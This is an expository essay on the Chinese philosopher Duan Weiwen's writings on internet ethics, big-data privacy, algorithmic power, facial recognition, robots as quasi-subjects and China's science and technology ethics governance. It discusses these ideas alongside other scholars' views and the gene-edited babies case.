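# Duan Weiwen on the ethics and governance of AI

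## Duan's career and his early ethics of the internet, to 2014

Duan Weiwen (段伟文) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy. He has written on the ethics of new technologies for more than two decades, first on the internet and later on big data, algorithms, robots and AI. In his early work on internet ethics, he asks who gains power over whom as people come to live much of their lives online, and what kind of ethics could weaken that power.

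### Training, posts and discipline

Duan took a Bachelor of Science in physics at Central China Normal University, then a master's degree and a doctorate in philosophy of science and technology at Renmin University of China, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Weiwen Duan*. The institute, a think tank based in Los Angeles, wrote the profile for his 2020–2021 fellowship at its China Center, when he planned to study the ethics of facial recognition.

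In 2020–2021 he directed the department of philosophy of science and technology in CASS's Institute of Philosophy and CASS's Research Center for Science, Technology and Society. He was also a distinguished professor at the academy's university and a deputy chairman of the Committee of Big Data Experts of China. He may have given up some of these offices since. He had earlier been a visiting scholar at Oxford, the Colorado School of Mines and the University of Pittsburgh. The Berggruen Institute gives no dates for any of these posts. Besides the fellowship and his books, it dates only a state-funded project on the "intelligence revolution" (2017–2022), whose title already contains his later term, deep technologization.

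In China, "philosophy of science and technology" is an academic discipline with Marxist origins. Until 1987 it was called "dialectics of nature" (自然辩证法), after the unfinished book in which Friedrich Engels looked for dialectical laws in the natural sciences. *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China* (Liu Baojie, 2026) begins its account in June 1956, when the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a research group on the subject under Yu Guangyuan. Much of the early work dealt with practical questions in industry. In 1960 a group in Harbin published an article on the "contradictions" inside a machine tool, which interested Mao Zedong and was reprinted in the Party journal *Red Flag*.

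Liu Dachun (2023), in *The Rise of the Philosophy of Science and Technology in China*, writes that the dialectics of nature prepared the ground for the present discipline, which he describes as a source of new thinking about China's development and a part of the country's social changes. Lei Huanjie (2025), in *From “Science, Technology, and Philosophy” to “Philosophy of Science and Technology”*, extends the discipline's history beyond this Marxist line to include an earlier current of Chinese thought about science, technology and philosophy.

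CASS grew out of the Academy of Sciences in 1977. It ranks as a ministry under the State Council, China's cabinet, and serves the state as both its leading academy for philosophy and the social sciences and a think tank. Duan therefore writes about power from inside a state institution, which is relevant to his discussion of information filtering.

Two of Duan's books from these years, *Truss up Time: Technology and Life World* (2001) and *Acceptable Science: Reflection on the Foundation of Contemporary Science* (2014), are about subjects other than internet ethics. "Life world" is Edmund Husserl's term for the world as people live in it, before science describes it. Duan's interest in how technology enters that world continues through his internet ethics and into his later work on deep technologization. The title of the 2014 book suggests a related interest in the terms on which people should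 accept science.

### The chapter on knowledge and power

Duan published *Ethical Reflection on Cyberspace* in 2002. In a chapter for a volume on applied ethics, *超越“知识—权力”结构的信息伦理反思* ("Reflections on Information Ethics beyond the Knowledge–Power Structure"), Duan (2008) widens the topic from cyberspace to "information space". By this he means any space-like realm that people create with information and communication technology, such as cyberspace or "mobile space". He builds the argument almost entirely from European philosophy. Five of the chapter's eleven notes refer to Martin Heidegger and none to Marx or Engels. This fits Liu Baojie's account of the period, which describes 2001–2015 as years of translating and assessing foreign philosophy of technology and places the field's marked return to Marx after them.

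Duan starts by asking what kind of space the internet is. Early modern thinkers pictured space as a container for objects, while existentialists described it from the standpoint of someone living in it. He draws on both views and distinguishes three dimensions.

- **Objectification (对象性).** Heidegger held that modern technology makes everything, people included, appear as stock waiting for use. In information space this happens when someone extracts data from whatever can be known and makes it computable, so as to process it in advance and control it in real time. Knowledge, too, comes away from the people who created it and becomes a resource to produce, exchange and use.
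- **Intentionality (意向性).** Philosophers use this word for the mind's directedness towards things. People online look for what matters to them and put out information for others to find. "Near" then means whatever has their attention, and "far" whatever does not.
- **Intersubjectivity (交互性).** People are in this space together. But they do not meet on neutral ground, because what Duan calls a "worldmaking power" has already shaped what they can attend to and how they can meet.

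The argument that follows depends mostly on intentionality. If people's attention makes the space what it is, then whoever can steer their attention can remake the space and, to some extent, the people in it.

The phrase "knowledge–power structure" comes from Michel Foucault's claim that modern knowledge works as a technique of discipline, so that everyone is both its subject and its object. Duan finds two feedback loops that strengthen this structure in information space. In the "technology spiral", each advance in information technology creates demand for more, which entrenches the companies that supply it. The "market spiral" is based on Metcalfe's law, which says that a network's value to each member grows with the number of other members. With *n* users, each of whom can reach *n* − 1 others, total value grows as *n*(*n* − 1), or roughly *n*². Going from 1,000 users to 2,000 therefore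 roughly doubles the network's value to each user and quadruples its total value, while people who stay outside lose more and more.

Duan argues that ordinary users can rarely lead, even though the network's value comes from their numbers, because the market spiral operates on top of the technology spiral. Metcalfe's law concerns how much value a network has and does not explain who collects it. To explain that, he would need an account of who owns the network or how hard it is for users to leave. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's *Information Rules*, which he cites for the law, discusses such lock-in at length, but he does not use that part of the book.

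Duan argues that businesses in the "attention economy" hold people by cultivating desire, which he regards as the strongest form of intentionality. These businesses turn the attention of many into the wealth of a few, and leave people with less attention for asking whether this is legitimate or fair. He explains compulsive online gaming similarly. A game's design offers temptations that players find hard to resist, and so acts directly on intentionality rather than on the chemistry of the nerves, as a drug does. Absorbed players also lose the time cues of the physical world and may end up measuring time by feeling alone.

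Duan calls the harm in all this "falling", a term he takes from Heidegger. People are frightened of choosing their own lives, so they slip into doing what "one" does, and idle talk and curiosity replace choice. He thinks they can also lose themselves online in identities built from a group's fantasies.

The politically delicate passage is about "information barriers". Duan grants that filtering, or even surveillance of the kind Foucault described, can help information security. But he says filters may also block neutral information and new ways of producing knowledge. They generally leave corrosive entertainment alone because too many interests are involved in it, and information consumers suffer as a result. He names no country or agency, but a reader in China in 2008 would have had little trouble recognizing what he was criticizing.

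### The ethics he proposes

Duan thinks the structure leaves users some room to act. He notes that the independent cyberspace the activist John Perry Barlow predicted never arrived, but that users had gained some real power to disclose information, defend themselves as consumers and criticise academic work. He tries to expand this power through his ethics.

It begins with information rights: to access and publish information, to privacy, intellectual property and security, and to the preservation of cultural diversity. Duan first describes these rights as the result of mutual constraint and compromise among the parties. They are at least negative rights, meaning that others must not interfere. Compromise alone would be a weak foundation for them, since stronger parties get better terms, and he has just argued that the parties are very unequal.

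In "Justice for information ecology", Duan argues by analogy with environmental justice that people can no longer step outside information space. It has become an artificial habitat, and having and using information has become a necessity of life. He concludes that information rights should count as natural or human rights, and that some of them, above all access, might become positive rights, which oblige somebody to provide the thing in question. He does not say who would have to provide it. He also argues that people are responsible for what they do in virtual settings and should judge their actions there by the near and distant effects, both online and offline.

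The rest of the proposal concerns communities and individuals. Duan recommends that online communities govern themselves by starting from an initial consensus and a first set of rules, then talking through and amending the rules whenever a new conflict arises. Because each person also faces the screen alone, he considers an "ethics of the self" fundamental. Following Foucault's late work on "technologies of the self", he recommends reflection and self-management as a defence against addiction and fragmented identity. He adds that the pursuit of happiness online must not obstruct other people's legitimate pursuit of theirs, whether by intention or in effect, and that present pleasure must not weaken a person's future capacity to develop and be happy.

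Duan calls this approach "life politics", the sociologist Anthony Giddens's term for politics about how to live, as distinct from large-scale struggles for emancipation. He wants grassroots power to check hierarchical power while individuals work on themselves. This seems unlikely to slow either spiral. The grassroots groups depend on networks that the dominant suppliers run, and users who master their own habits don't reduce those suppliers' power. Duan says almost nothing about competition law, public ownership or regulation, the obvious tools against a self-reinforcing concentration of power.

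### Three contemporaries

Sun Weiping, Duan's colleague at the Institute of Philosophy, describes the internet differently in the same 2008 volume. In *直面挑战的网络伦理* ("Internet Ethics Facing Its Challenges"), he says it has no owner or centre, so no person, institution or state can control it. He expects it to favour a more participatory and democratic order, and he treats technology as a tool whose effects depend on how people choose to use it. He also acknowledges inequality, reporting that developed countries had 16% of the world's population but 90% of its network hosts, and that service providers, internet companies and powerful users tend to write the rules. Sun sees this inequality as a departure from what the network was meant to be, whereas Duan sees it as part of how the network works, a view that better fits the later rise of a few giant platforms.

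Liu Dachun and his doctoral student Zhang Xingzhao, both at Renmin University, were much closer to Duan. In *网络伦理的若干视点* ("A Few Viewpoints on Internet Ethics"), they also find a knowledge–power structure in the network, made up of knowledge, experts and capital, and want a just distribution of information rights. They cite Duan's 2002 book and a 2000 article by Liu and Duan, so the idea probably developed through shared discussion.

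Liu and Zhang disagree with Duan about the remedy. He hopes to dissolve the structure from below, but they argue that it will persist as long as network technology keeps developing, so ethics should aim to restrain it. They look for a balance between utilitarian and rights-based theories and settle on an ethics of responsibility, drawing on Max Weber and Hans Jonas. Under their plan, experts must answer for the social effects of what they build, the public must improve its information literacy, and government must legislate on matters such as intellectual property and cybercrime. They examine desire and attention less closely than Duan does, but they assign duties to the people who hold the power.

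The best-known theory called "information ethics" belongs to the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi, who first presented it in 1998. In *Information Ethics*, Floridi argues that theories centred on actions work badly when applied to computers. A hacker who sees everything as a game may accept that everyone should play by the same rules, and so pass Kant's test of universality while doing damage. He therefore focuses on the "patient", meaning whatever is on the receiving end of an action, rather than on the agent or the action. Medical and environmental ethics had already extended moral concern in this direction, and land ethics extended it to every component of the environment. Floridi conceives of information ethics as likewise "object-oriented".

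Floridi and Duan both borrow from environmental thought. Floridi uses it to extend moral concern beyond human beings, whereas Duan holds that the environment matters because people have to live in it, and he draws a conclusion about human rights. Floridi's classification would place Duan's ethics of the self among the older theories centred on the agent, such as Greek virtue ethics.

They also disagree about who the strong party is. Floridi notes that individuals can become targets of "automatically tailored actions" and that power online is very unequal, but his example of someone strong enough to ignore the social contract is the hacker, who will probably never be caught. For Duan, the strong party is the supplier of the technology, who does not need to break any rules.

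## Data, algorithms and robots, 2014 to 2021

In these years Duan widened his subject from the internet, as a space people enter, to the data they leave behind wherever they go. In 2020 Shanghai People's Press published his book *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization* (信息文明的伦理基础). "Information civilization" is his name for a society organised around information technology. His 2008 chapter dealt mainly with businesses that capture people's attention, but he now also had to deal with companies and public bodies that predict what people will do and treat them accordingly.

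He set out the problem in a June 2021 talk, "People Under the Gaze of Data", at a forum in Hangzhou. The Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* summarizes the talk.

### Privacy under big data

Duan uses the phrase "gaze of data" to mean that digital traces make people measurable and so turn them into a new object of knowledge, in Foucault's sense. Only some people and organisations have the right to look. Most of the people they look at have little idea where the data come from or how anyone uses them to gain power. Duan relies on Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* to explain the commercial motive. Zuboff argues that companies such as Google turn records of behaviour into a "behavioural surplus", which they use to understand users, influence them and make a profit.

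Duan thinks that keeping the content of chats and phone calls secret protects people much less than they suppose. Analysts mostly use metadata, such as the time, length and location of a call, rather than the content that people often worry about. A fifty-minute call to a psychotherapist every Tuesday reveals a good deal, even if nobody listens to it.

The legal scholar Yu Chengfeng (2021), in *信息隐私权的宪法时刻* ("The Constitutional Moment of the Right to Information Privacy"), draws a similar conclusion. He writes that modern privacy law rests on the idea that individuals control information about themselves, and that big data has destroyed the technical assumptions behind it. He wants to base privacy on trust and social relations instead, and to analyse it in terms of power as well as rights.

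If privacy is mainly a question of power, however, it is hard to say what is wrong with a watcher who sees everything and never acts on it. In *隐私的价值独特性* ("The Distinct Value of Privacy"), Chen Jinghui (2022) criticizes theories that reduce privacy to other values. He argues that under these theories people can claim to be treated only as the particular individuals they are, which can lead to a denial of their humanity and so injure human dignity. On Chen's view, such a watcher may already have done wrong. Duan makes no comparable argument in his talk because he concentrates on what others do with the data.

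Duan's main image for the lasting effect is the "data scar". He describes data as a second skin, on which every contact with a place or a person leaves a mark. He says others will notice an unfavourable or suspicious mark, and the person who bears it cannot remove it.

### How a label becomes a decision

Duan gives an example from football. If more men than women watch Argentinian matches, a system will probably label anyone who watches them as male, whatever their gender.

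Suppose 1,000 users watch, 700 of them men and 300 women. A system that labels them all "male" is right 700 times, while a coin toss would be right about 500 times. An advertiser would pay for the difference, even though the system is wrong about every woman. Duan explains this attitude with Hans Vaihinger's philosophy of "as if", according to which people form general ideas to find their way in the world rather than to copy it. In the same way, the platform can treat a user as if she were a man, without knowing who she is, as long as doing so improves its results.

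He connects the football example with a change in how institutions govern people. Foucault described a "disciplinary society", in which institutions such as schools and prisons train people to behave. Duan thinks that we now live in what Gilles Deleuze called a "society of control", and that "hard" biopolitics, the direct management of people's lives and bodies, is giving way to a "soft" kind. In the example, the system changes the woman's options by sorting her, without anyone ordering her to do anything.

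Duan's example covers only the labelling of a user. At the same forum, the legal scholar Xu Ke said that algorithms first build a profile of a person, then use it to choose which content, products and prices that person sees, and finally make decisions without human intervention. For example, a car insurer might rely on the platform's profiles and regard young men as bad risks. If the platform labelled a young woman "male" because she watches Argentinian football, it would not show her the insurer's cheapest offer. If she applied anyway, a program would charge her the higher, male rate without any employee looking at her case.

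Xu Ke also listed the protections he found in the Personal Information Protection Law, which China's legislature passed that August. She could object under the law that she had never given informed consent to the profile, or that it was more detailed than necessary. She could also switch off personalised recommendations. She could demand an explanation of the premium, refuse the automated decision and ask for a human to intervene.

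These rights help her most with the premium, because she can see it. They do little about the cheap offer she never saw, and Duan's point about ignorance matters most here, because people cannot contest what they don't notice. Another speaker, the philosopher Peter Hershock, worried more about how companies acquire data than about what they use it for. A right to contest decisions does little to change how data is collected. Hershock argued that people can refuse to use a particular tool but have no "exit rights" from a technology that has reorganised the society around them.

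Government use of automated systems raises the same difficulty, with more at stake. In *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* ("Rule-of-Law Risks in Digitally Empowered Government Regulation"), Zhang Qingbo (2025) warns that these systems can skip the steps at which a citizen would normally get a hearing. He proposes that the systems notify people of their procedural rights and pause so that they can be heard, that citizens be allowed to refuse a purely algorithmic decision, and that officials check results by hand.

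Duan uses the term "possibility management" for the use of past data to decide what opportunities people have now and in the future. He asks whether a society may do this as a general practice. The question goes further than Xu Ke's remedies, because it would remain even if every decision came with an explanation and an appeal. Duan leaves it open, saying that current law and ethics cannot answer it, and calls for a new social contract to balance technological progress against risk.

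Duan does not reject government by data. He thinks technology could help solve many social problems more efficiently, provided that people guard against "machine bureaucracies" and the belief that every problem has a technical solution. He explains the present conflicts with the sociologist William Ogburn's idea of "culture lag", in which law, ethics and belief fall behind material change. This explanation is rather too optimistic for his own argument, because it suggests that the conflicts will ease once the rules catch up, even though companies that profit from watching people have reason to delay those rules.

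### Facial recognition

Duan planned to lead the drafting of a comprehensive report at the end of his fellowship project on facial recognition. According to the Berggruen Institute, he wanted to learn from attitudes in other societies and draw on China's own culture and philosophy. It is unclear whether the report was published.

When Duan took up facial recognition, Chinese businesses were already using it for online payments, residential security and hospital check-in, and the country's first civil case about it was under way in the city where he later gave his talk. Lao Dongyan (2022), a law professor at Tsinghua University, sets out the facts in *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析* ("A Jurisprudential Analysis of the Judgments in the 'First Facial Recognition Case'").

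In April 2019 Guo Bing paid Hangzhou Safari Park 1,360 yuan for an annual pass for two people. The park took the couple's names, identity numbers, photographs and fingerprints. It then decided to replace fingerprint checks with facial recognition, and in October it told pass holders they could not enter normally unless they registered their faces. Guo sued. The trial court awarded him 1,038 yuan, 678 for his contractual loss and 360 for travel, and ordered the park to delete his facial data, including the photograph. It rejected his other claims, including a request to declare the compulsory checks invalid.

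Lao welcomes the courts' recognition of a right to deletion, which shows that a data scar need not be permanent. But she thinks they read the law selectively in favour of industry, leaving individuals with little reason to sue and companies with little to fear. The small award supports her view, since few people would go through two courts for about 1,000 yuan.

The rules have since moved towards Guo's position. Under the Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology, in force since June 2025, an organisation must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need for using facial recognition, and may not make it the only way to verify identity if another method would serve the same purpose. A visitor at a gate can therefore ask for another way in. People walking down a street have no equivalent choice, because cameras in public places remain lawful where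 they are required for public security and marked by signs.

That difference matters because of what the technology does with a face. In the classic "eigenface" method, a computer treats each photograph as a long list of pixel values, *x*. It subtracts the average face, *μ*, and finds a small set of patterns, *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, that account for most of the variation between faces. It can then approximate any face as

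*x* ≈ *μ* + *w*₁*u*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*u*ₖ

and store only the weights, *w*₁ to *w*ₖ. To recognise someone, it looks for the stored weights closest to the new ones. A picture of 10,000 pixels might shrink to fifty numbers.

Some scholars see this as a return of physiognomy, the practice of reading character from faces. Zhu and Qiu, in *Shadowing Faces*, consider the resemblance superficial. Francis Galton made his composite portraits in the nineteenth century to reveal human types, with eugenic and racist aims. Facial recognition, by contrast, mainly tracks people, although Zhu and Qiu think it continues old prejudices against particular groups. They worry most that it reduces a person to a data structure. Their argument supports Duan's emphasis, since a string of weights can link a person's traces across all the cameras that record them, even though it reveals nothing about character.

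### Robots as quasi-subjects

In a 2017 article, *人工智能时代的价值审度与伦理调适* ("Value Assessment and Ethical Adjustment in the Age of AI"), Duan asked who is responsible for a machine's actions. Hou Naizhen (侯乃禎, 2022) summarises the article in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("On the Current State of AI Ethics Research in China"). Duan calls AI a "quasi-subject", meaning that it appears to be a subject but has no will, self-consciousness or freedom, and only imitates their functions, as people designed it to.

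He also rejects setting AI on one side and humanity on the other. His basic model has three parties: a controller, the AI together with its designer, and an ordinary user. He derives two demands from it. Designers must consider society and humankind as well as their users, which he calls responsible innovation. Anyone assigning blame for harm must distinguish responsibility for design from responsibility for control.

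The safari park shows why this is useful. The park was the controller, the maker of the gates was the designer, and Guo was the user. If a gate misread faces, the maker would be responsible. But even if the gates had worked perfectly, Guo would still have had a complaint against the park, because it had shut off the other way in.

The model works less well when one company fills two roles. In his talk, Duan mentions the dispute over Tesla's data and points out that assisted driving depends on constantly collecting data from the road and inside the car. A carmaker that keeps collecting this data after the sale is the system's designer and also partly its controller. Pedestrians filmed by the car are not designers, controllers or users, so only the designer's general duty to society protects them.

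Other Chinese philosophers whom Hou discusses draw the boundary of moral agency differently. Liu Yong'an (2021) is closest to Duan. He argues that present AI cannot be a moral agent because it lacks conscious experience, a first-person point of view and empathy. Wu Tongli (2020) argues that an AI that judges situations independently and adjusts its rules to reach a decision is autonomous and deserves recognition as a moral agent. Greater capability alone can bring machines closer to Wu's standard, but not to Duan's. Duan's position has the practical advantage that nobody can shift the blame onto the robot.

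Dai Yibin (2020) thinks people might owe something to a robot that has mastered language and either actively engages with people, as a care robot does with an old person, or has a meaningful relationship with someone. This makes a robot's moral standing depend partly on human attachment, which may be mistaken or may be what a manufacturer intended.

Chen Xiaoping, who heads the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, reports some evidence of such attachment from experiments with Jiajia, an interactive robot developed there. Participants clearly felt that Jiajia was neither a person nor a thing. Chen believes that people generally don't care whether a robot's emotions are real, and he asks whether society should accept this tendency or correct it.

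If he is right, telling users that a robot is only a quasi-subject will do little to weaken their attachment, since they already know that. Duan's earlier argument about the attention economy then applies to social robots too, because making people fond of a product is another way for a company to hold their attention.

China now regulates this area directly through its Interim Measures for the Administration of Human-like AI Interaction Services, which took effect in July 2026. In a commentary on AI and human dignity, the philosopher Tong Shijun (2026) cites an article by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and describes the measures as a ban on AI companions for minors. Such a ban places the duty on the provider, who controls the service, rather than relying on young users to see through the imitation. Chen's question would still apply to adults.

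### Xu Meng's objection

All of this assumes that sorting people by algorithm is an exercise of power and therefore a matter for ethics. In *Before Ethical Thoughts* (2026), Xu Meng, a doctoral student at Wuhan University, argues that critics of algorithms often turn to ethics too early. He does not discuss Duan, but his argument applies to any theory of algorithmic power that treats harm as a sign that someone has done wrong.

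He identifies three "innate technical defects" in machine learning. The first is dependence on data. A model learns from examples, so it fails if they are too few, of poor quality or unlike the cases it is later used on. A self-driving car trained only on motorways will drive badly in a city. The second is bias. To group or rank anything, an algorithm must give some features more weight than others, and it cannot make predictions without assumptions. The third is opacity, meaning that even the developers of a large model may be unable to say how it reached a result.

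Xu calls these defects "pre-ethical". He grants that their social consequences are ethical matters, but he considers the defects themselves neutral and thinks it is unreasonable to demand their removal. He would rather reduce the damage. He favours "envelopment", an idea from the Dutch scholar Scott Robbins, which means restricting where a system operates and what inputs and outputs it may have.

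The football example partly supports him. If the system's only data about people is that they watch Argentinian matches, it has to give men and women the same label and can't separate the 300 women from the 700 men, whatever its designers intend. More data about each person could improve the labels but would require more surveillance. Yao Xin, a computer scientist at the Hangzhou forum, described further conflicts between accuracy and fairness and between different measures of fairness. Anyone who calls for an unbiased algorithm must say which of these goals to give up.

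But the bias in a working system isn't necessarily neutral. The mathematics didn't require the insurer to guess a woman's sex and use that guess, or to make her bear the cost when it was wrong. Xu's account of opacity has the same weakness. He counts trade secrecy among its ethically neutral causes, although a company chooses to keep a secret. He also notes that some researchers now design models to be interpretable from the start, so using an opaque model is also a choice when an interpretable one would work.

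Lao calls technological neutrality false and misleading because technology shapes society as well as operating within a technical system. Chen Xiaoping takes a more moderate position at the forum, regarding research on algorithms as usually value-neutral but their application as not neutral, and he would regulate the two differently. This keeps what is right in Xu's argument, since a learning method may have limits that are nobody's fault, but someone always decides to charge a premium or lock a gate.

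*Unveiling Algorithmic Power and Its Abstract Domination in the Digital Intelligence Era* goes to the opposite extreme from Xu, tracing the design of algorithms to their developers' preferences and intentions under the "logic of capital". That fits the insurer's pricing well enough, but it cannot explain why engineers fail to understand some models even though they want to.

In *Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance*, Zhang and Li look for the source of the risk in the assumptions behind governments' use of algorithms. One problem they identify is the self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose a system rates someone a poor prospect, so a training programme turns him away. He then does worse, and his record confirms the rating. Better data would not expose the mistake, because the decision helped to produce the data. This is the danger in Duan's possibility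 management, and Xu's three defects do not cover it.

The objection therefore does not defeat Duan's argument, which does not depend on algorithms making mistakes. The more accurately a company can predict what people will do, the more power it has over them, so fixing every defect Xu identifies would make Duan's problem worse. Xu's remedy also brings him closer to Duan than he seems to expect, because enveloping a system requires somebody to decide which parts of life it may enter, and Duan's question about possibility management is about where those limits should be.

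## Deep technologization and China's technology ethics rules, 2017 to 2025

From 2017 to 2022, while he was also writing about data and algorithms, Duan led a broader project on how technology affects human beings. It was a "major project" of the National Social Science Fund, China's largest public fund for social research. Its Chinese title, as given by the Berggruen Institute, translates as "Philosophical Research on the Intelligence Revolution and the Prospects of the Deep Technologization of Humankind". In the same years, the Chinese state was building a system of ethics rules for science and technology. Duan's 2025 article connects these rules to deep technologization.

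### Deep technologization

Duan uses "deep technologization" (深度科技化) for a condition in which science and technology reshape human beings and society from within. The project's English title translates the term as "Deepening Techno-scientific of Human Being", while the keywords of the 2025 article use "deep technological application". The Chinese title is clearer than either because it describes humankind as becoming technologized. The word "prospects" suggests that the project was meant to examine where this process is leading.

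Deep technologization concerns how technology changes people and society, rather than how much of it there is. Someone can fill a house with appliances and remain much the same person, whereas gene editing can alter the body a child is born with. Society can change in a similar way when institutions start to run on predictions about people, whether or not those people own any devices. This links deep technologization to algorithmic power. In *Ethical Calibration for an Intelligent Analysis Society*, Duan (2022) describes a society whose operation and governance depend on analysing behaviour with data and algorithms.

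Two Tsinghua scholars, Li Zhengfeng and Liu Yaoyao (2024), describe the same change historically. They write that technology used to replace physical work and now replaces mental work, which unsettles the old relation of master and servant between people and their tools. The journalist Wang Meihua (2026) gives an everyday example in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*. Calculators and search engines saved mental labour, but generative AI takes over some of the creating and reasoning itself, and teachers worry that students who hand in its work will lose the ability to think independently.

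The concept of deep technologization would be more useful with a criterion for which changes count as deep. Writing changed how people remember, and vaccination changes their immune systems, yet few would say deep technologization began with either. Something about present technology has to be different, such as the power to alter heredity or a company's ability to keep adjusting a technology after people depend on it.

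Other writers have mostly used the term as a name for the current period. Yao, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Exploration of ethical governance paths in medical science and technology*, cite an essay Duan published in July 2022 when they say that China has entered the "era of deep technologization". They don't define the term, and they pair it with "new quality productive forces", the slogan Xi Jinping introduced in 2023 for growth led by advanced technology. They describe the era as one of AI, gene technology, synthetic biology and similar fields, in which they say China is moving from "following" to "leading". They also credit the hospital researcher Wu Mengqiang with an earlier discussion of medical ethics in this era.

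Their practical complaint is that Chinese medical ethics still depends on "a committee plus a secretary" and reacts after something has gone wrong. They propose a permanent ethics office in each hospital and regular meetings with the people affected. The reforms are sensible, but a hospital could need them even if nothing had changed about what human beings are. As the phrase spreads, it loses what distinguishes Duan's idea from the ordinary claim.

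### Structural risks and provisional norms

According to its abstract, *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (Duan, 2025) starts from the idea that emerging technology transforms the "sociotechnical system", meaning technology together with the people, institutions and rules it works among. The ethical risks are therefore structural, and understanding them requires looking at how the system is changing.

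A more common approach sorts risks by type. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical risks of frontier science and technology*, list seven: risks to safety, life, privacy, the environment and morality, risks of catastrophe, and risks from combining technologies. A regulator can work through such a list item by item, but may miss harms that appear only when many acceptable acts add up.

Wang Tianmin and Gao Jianzhu (2022), in *The New Spirit of Ethical Governance*, give a good example, though they don't discuss Duan. They expect people with money or political position to get genetic and intelligent technologies first. This would add to natural differences between people a technological advantage that families could pass on. If every treatment were safe and every patient consented, a committee that reviews one treatment at a time would find nothing to object to, but society would still become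 more unequal.

Wang and Gao explain the danger in Marxist terms, as alienation driven by capital, rivalry between states and the pursuit of novelty in science. Duan's vocabulary of systems is more neutral and covers more cases, but it makes it easier to describe a structure without saying who profits from it. In his 2008 chapter on the internet, Duan had been quite blunt about who profited.

Duan's second step is to treat risk perception and ethical norms as "collective cognition" and as provisional working assumptions, which the relevant groups keep updating. One possible example is the rule that scientists may not grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. For decades no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long, so the rule did not restrict research in practice. In 2016 two teams came close to the limit, and calls to relax it followed. On Duan's view, scientists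 should obey the rule while it is in force, and the groups concerned should reconsider it as knowledge changes.

But the pressure to revise that rule came when it first began to stop anyone. Duan's account therefore needs a way to tell whether a norm is mistaken or merely inconvenient. In *Research on Adaptive Mechanisms of Ethical Review of Science and Technology*, Ma offers part of one, drawn from the theory of reflective equilibrium. Reviewers repeatedly compare their judgments about cases, their moral principles and their background knowledge, and adjust each in light of the others. A new laboratory technique would then be a reason to reconsider the rule, but the revised rule would still have to fit the principles and judgments people feel sure of.

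If the "relevant groups" include only researchers, companies and officials, the people affected by the results will have no part in the updating.

### How worry can make room for innovation

Duan writes that risk perception is systemic and malleable, and that it "both shapes and enlarges the space for innovation". This differs from the usual view that public worry slows innovation.

The medical "digital twin", one of the technologies Yao and colleagues discuss, shows how this could work. It is a virtual model of a patient's body on which doctors can plan an operation. Suppose half of a hospital's patients refuse one because they fear their data will leak. If the hospital then keeps the models on its own machines and deletes them after surgery, some of those patients may agree. The designers would have learned from the patients' worry which version people will accept, and the hospital could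 use digital twins for patients who had refused them.

But "malleable" also covers changes in perception that leave the risk the same. The hospital could win patients over with a reassuring advertisement without changing the system, and the room for innovation would grow just as much. Duan's claim is attractive only if perception changes because the technology or the safeguards have changed.

*中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI Legislation"), a 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, is more critical of public worry. It argues that "risk anxiety" lumps together dangers that belong to different stages and uses of AI, and so leads to early, strict and indiscriminate regulation. It proposes instead to match a system's capability and intelligence to the task it performs. The warning against drafting laws from a list of fears is fair, but it doesn't refute Duan's point, because even a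 mistaken fear affects whether patients will accept a treatment, and regulators have to deal with that too.

### Five proposals and the gene-edited babies

The article ends with five "preemptive" proposals. Its abstract names the life sciences and AI as the fields that cause the most concern but gives no particular cases. The best-known Chinese case in the life sciences is He Jiankui, a scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. In 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. His case is a useful test of the proposals because almost everyone agrees that he did wrong.

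Duan first wants to define ethical boundaries for scientific inquiry. Here the obvious boundary is between editing an embryo in a dish and starting a pregnancy with it. This is in some tension with his view that norms are provisional, since a boundary that people keep updating may not hold. The two ideas are compatible if the boundary may be moved only through a recognised collective process, and not by one scientist acting alone, as He Jiankui did.

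The second proposal, to set appropriate ethical and legal thresholds, raises the question of when a breach of ethics should become a matter for the courts. A court convicted He of practising medicine illegally, because no law dealt specifically with what he had done, and sentenced him to three years in prison. The legislature then made it an offence to implant gene-edited human embryos, with effect from March 2021. Zhao and Xie (2022), in *The Ethical Dimension of Science-Technology Governance and Its Legalization*, say that the relation between ethics and law in this field still needs clarifying. They propose that the law set up an orderly procedure for ethical deliberation and give the resulting guidance some binding force, which would settle more thresholds before a scandal occurs.

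Open and comprehensive governance mechanisms come third. Investigators found that He Jiankui had forged his ethics approval. A paper certificate from one institution was evidently too easy to fake, and a public register of approved trials would have let outsiders check whether his was approved.

Duan's fourth proposal is to improve public literacy in science and technology ethics. Wang (2026), in *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research*, reports an analysis of social media after the scandal. Officials and scientists condemned He Jiankui, but part of the public was strongly nationalist and thought getting ahead mattered more for China than following international ethical standards. Many people based their arguments on Hollywood films. These findings support the proposal, but they are also a problem for Duan's hopes about risk perception, because a group that updates its norms might update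 them in He Jiankui's favour.

The last proposal is the principle of proportionality, which requires that a measure suit its aim, that nothing milder would do, and that the benefit justify the harm. He Jiankui's experiment fails the second test because clinics can already prevent infection from fathers with HIV, like those in his trial, by washing the sperm. He exposed the girls, and any children they may have, to unknown genetic risks for very little gain. The principle can also restrain regulators. It would count against responding to the scandal with a ban on all gene editing, including treatments for sick adults that make no heritable changes.

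The proposals work well for this case, but it is an easy one because a single person secretly crossed a boundary. The structural risk that Wang and Gao describe has no such culprit. Boundaries and thresholds do little against it, so addressing it would depend mostly on the open mechanisms, which are the part of the proposals that most needs detail.

### The rules

In his abstract, Duan says only that ethical governance in China is "progressing at the institutional level". This progress began before He's experiment and sped up after it. In 2017, the State Council's plan for AI called for an initial system of laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025. In 2019, the leadership approved a plan for a national science and technology ethics committee, and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight principles for responsible AI.

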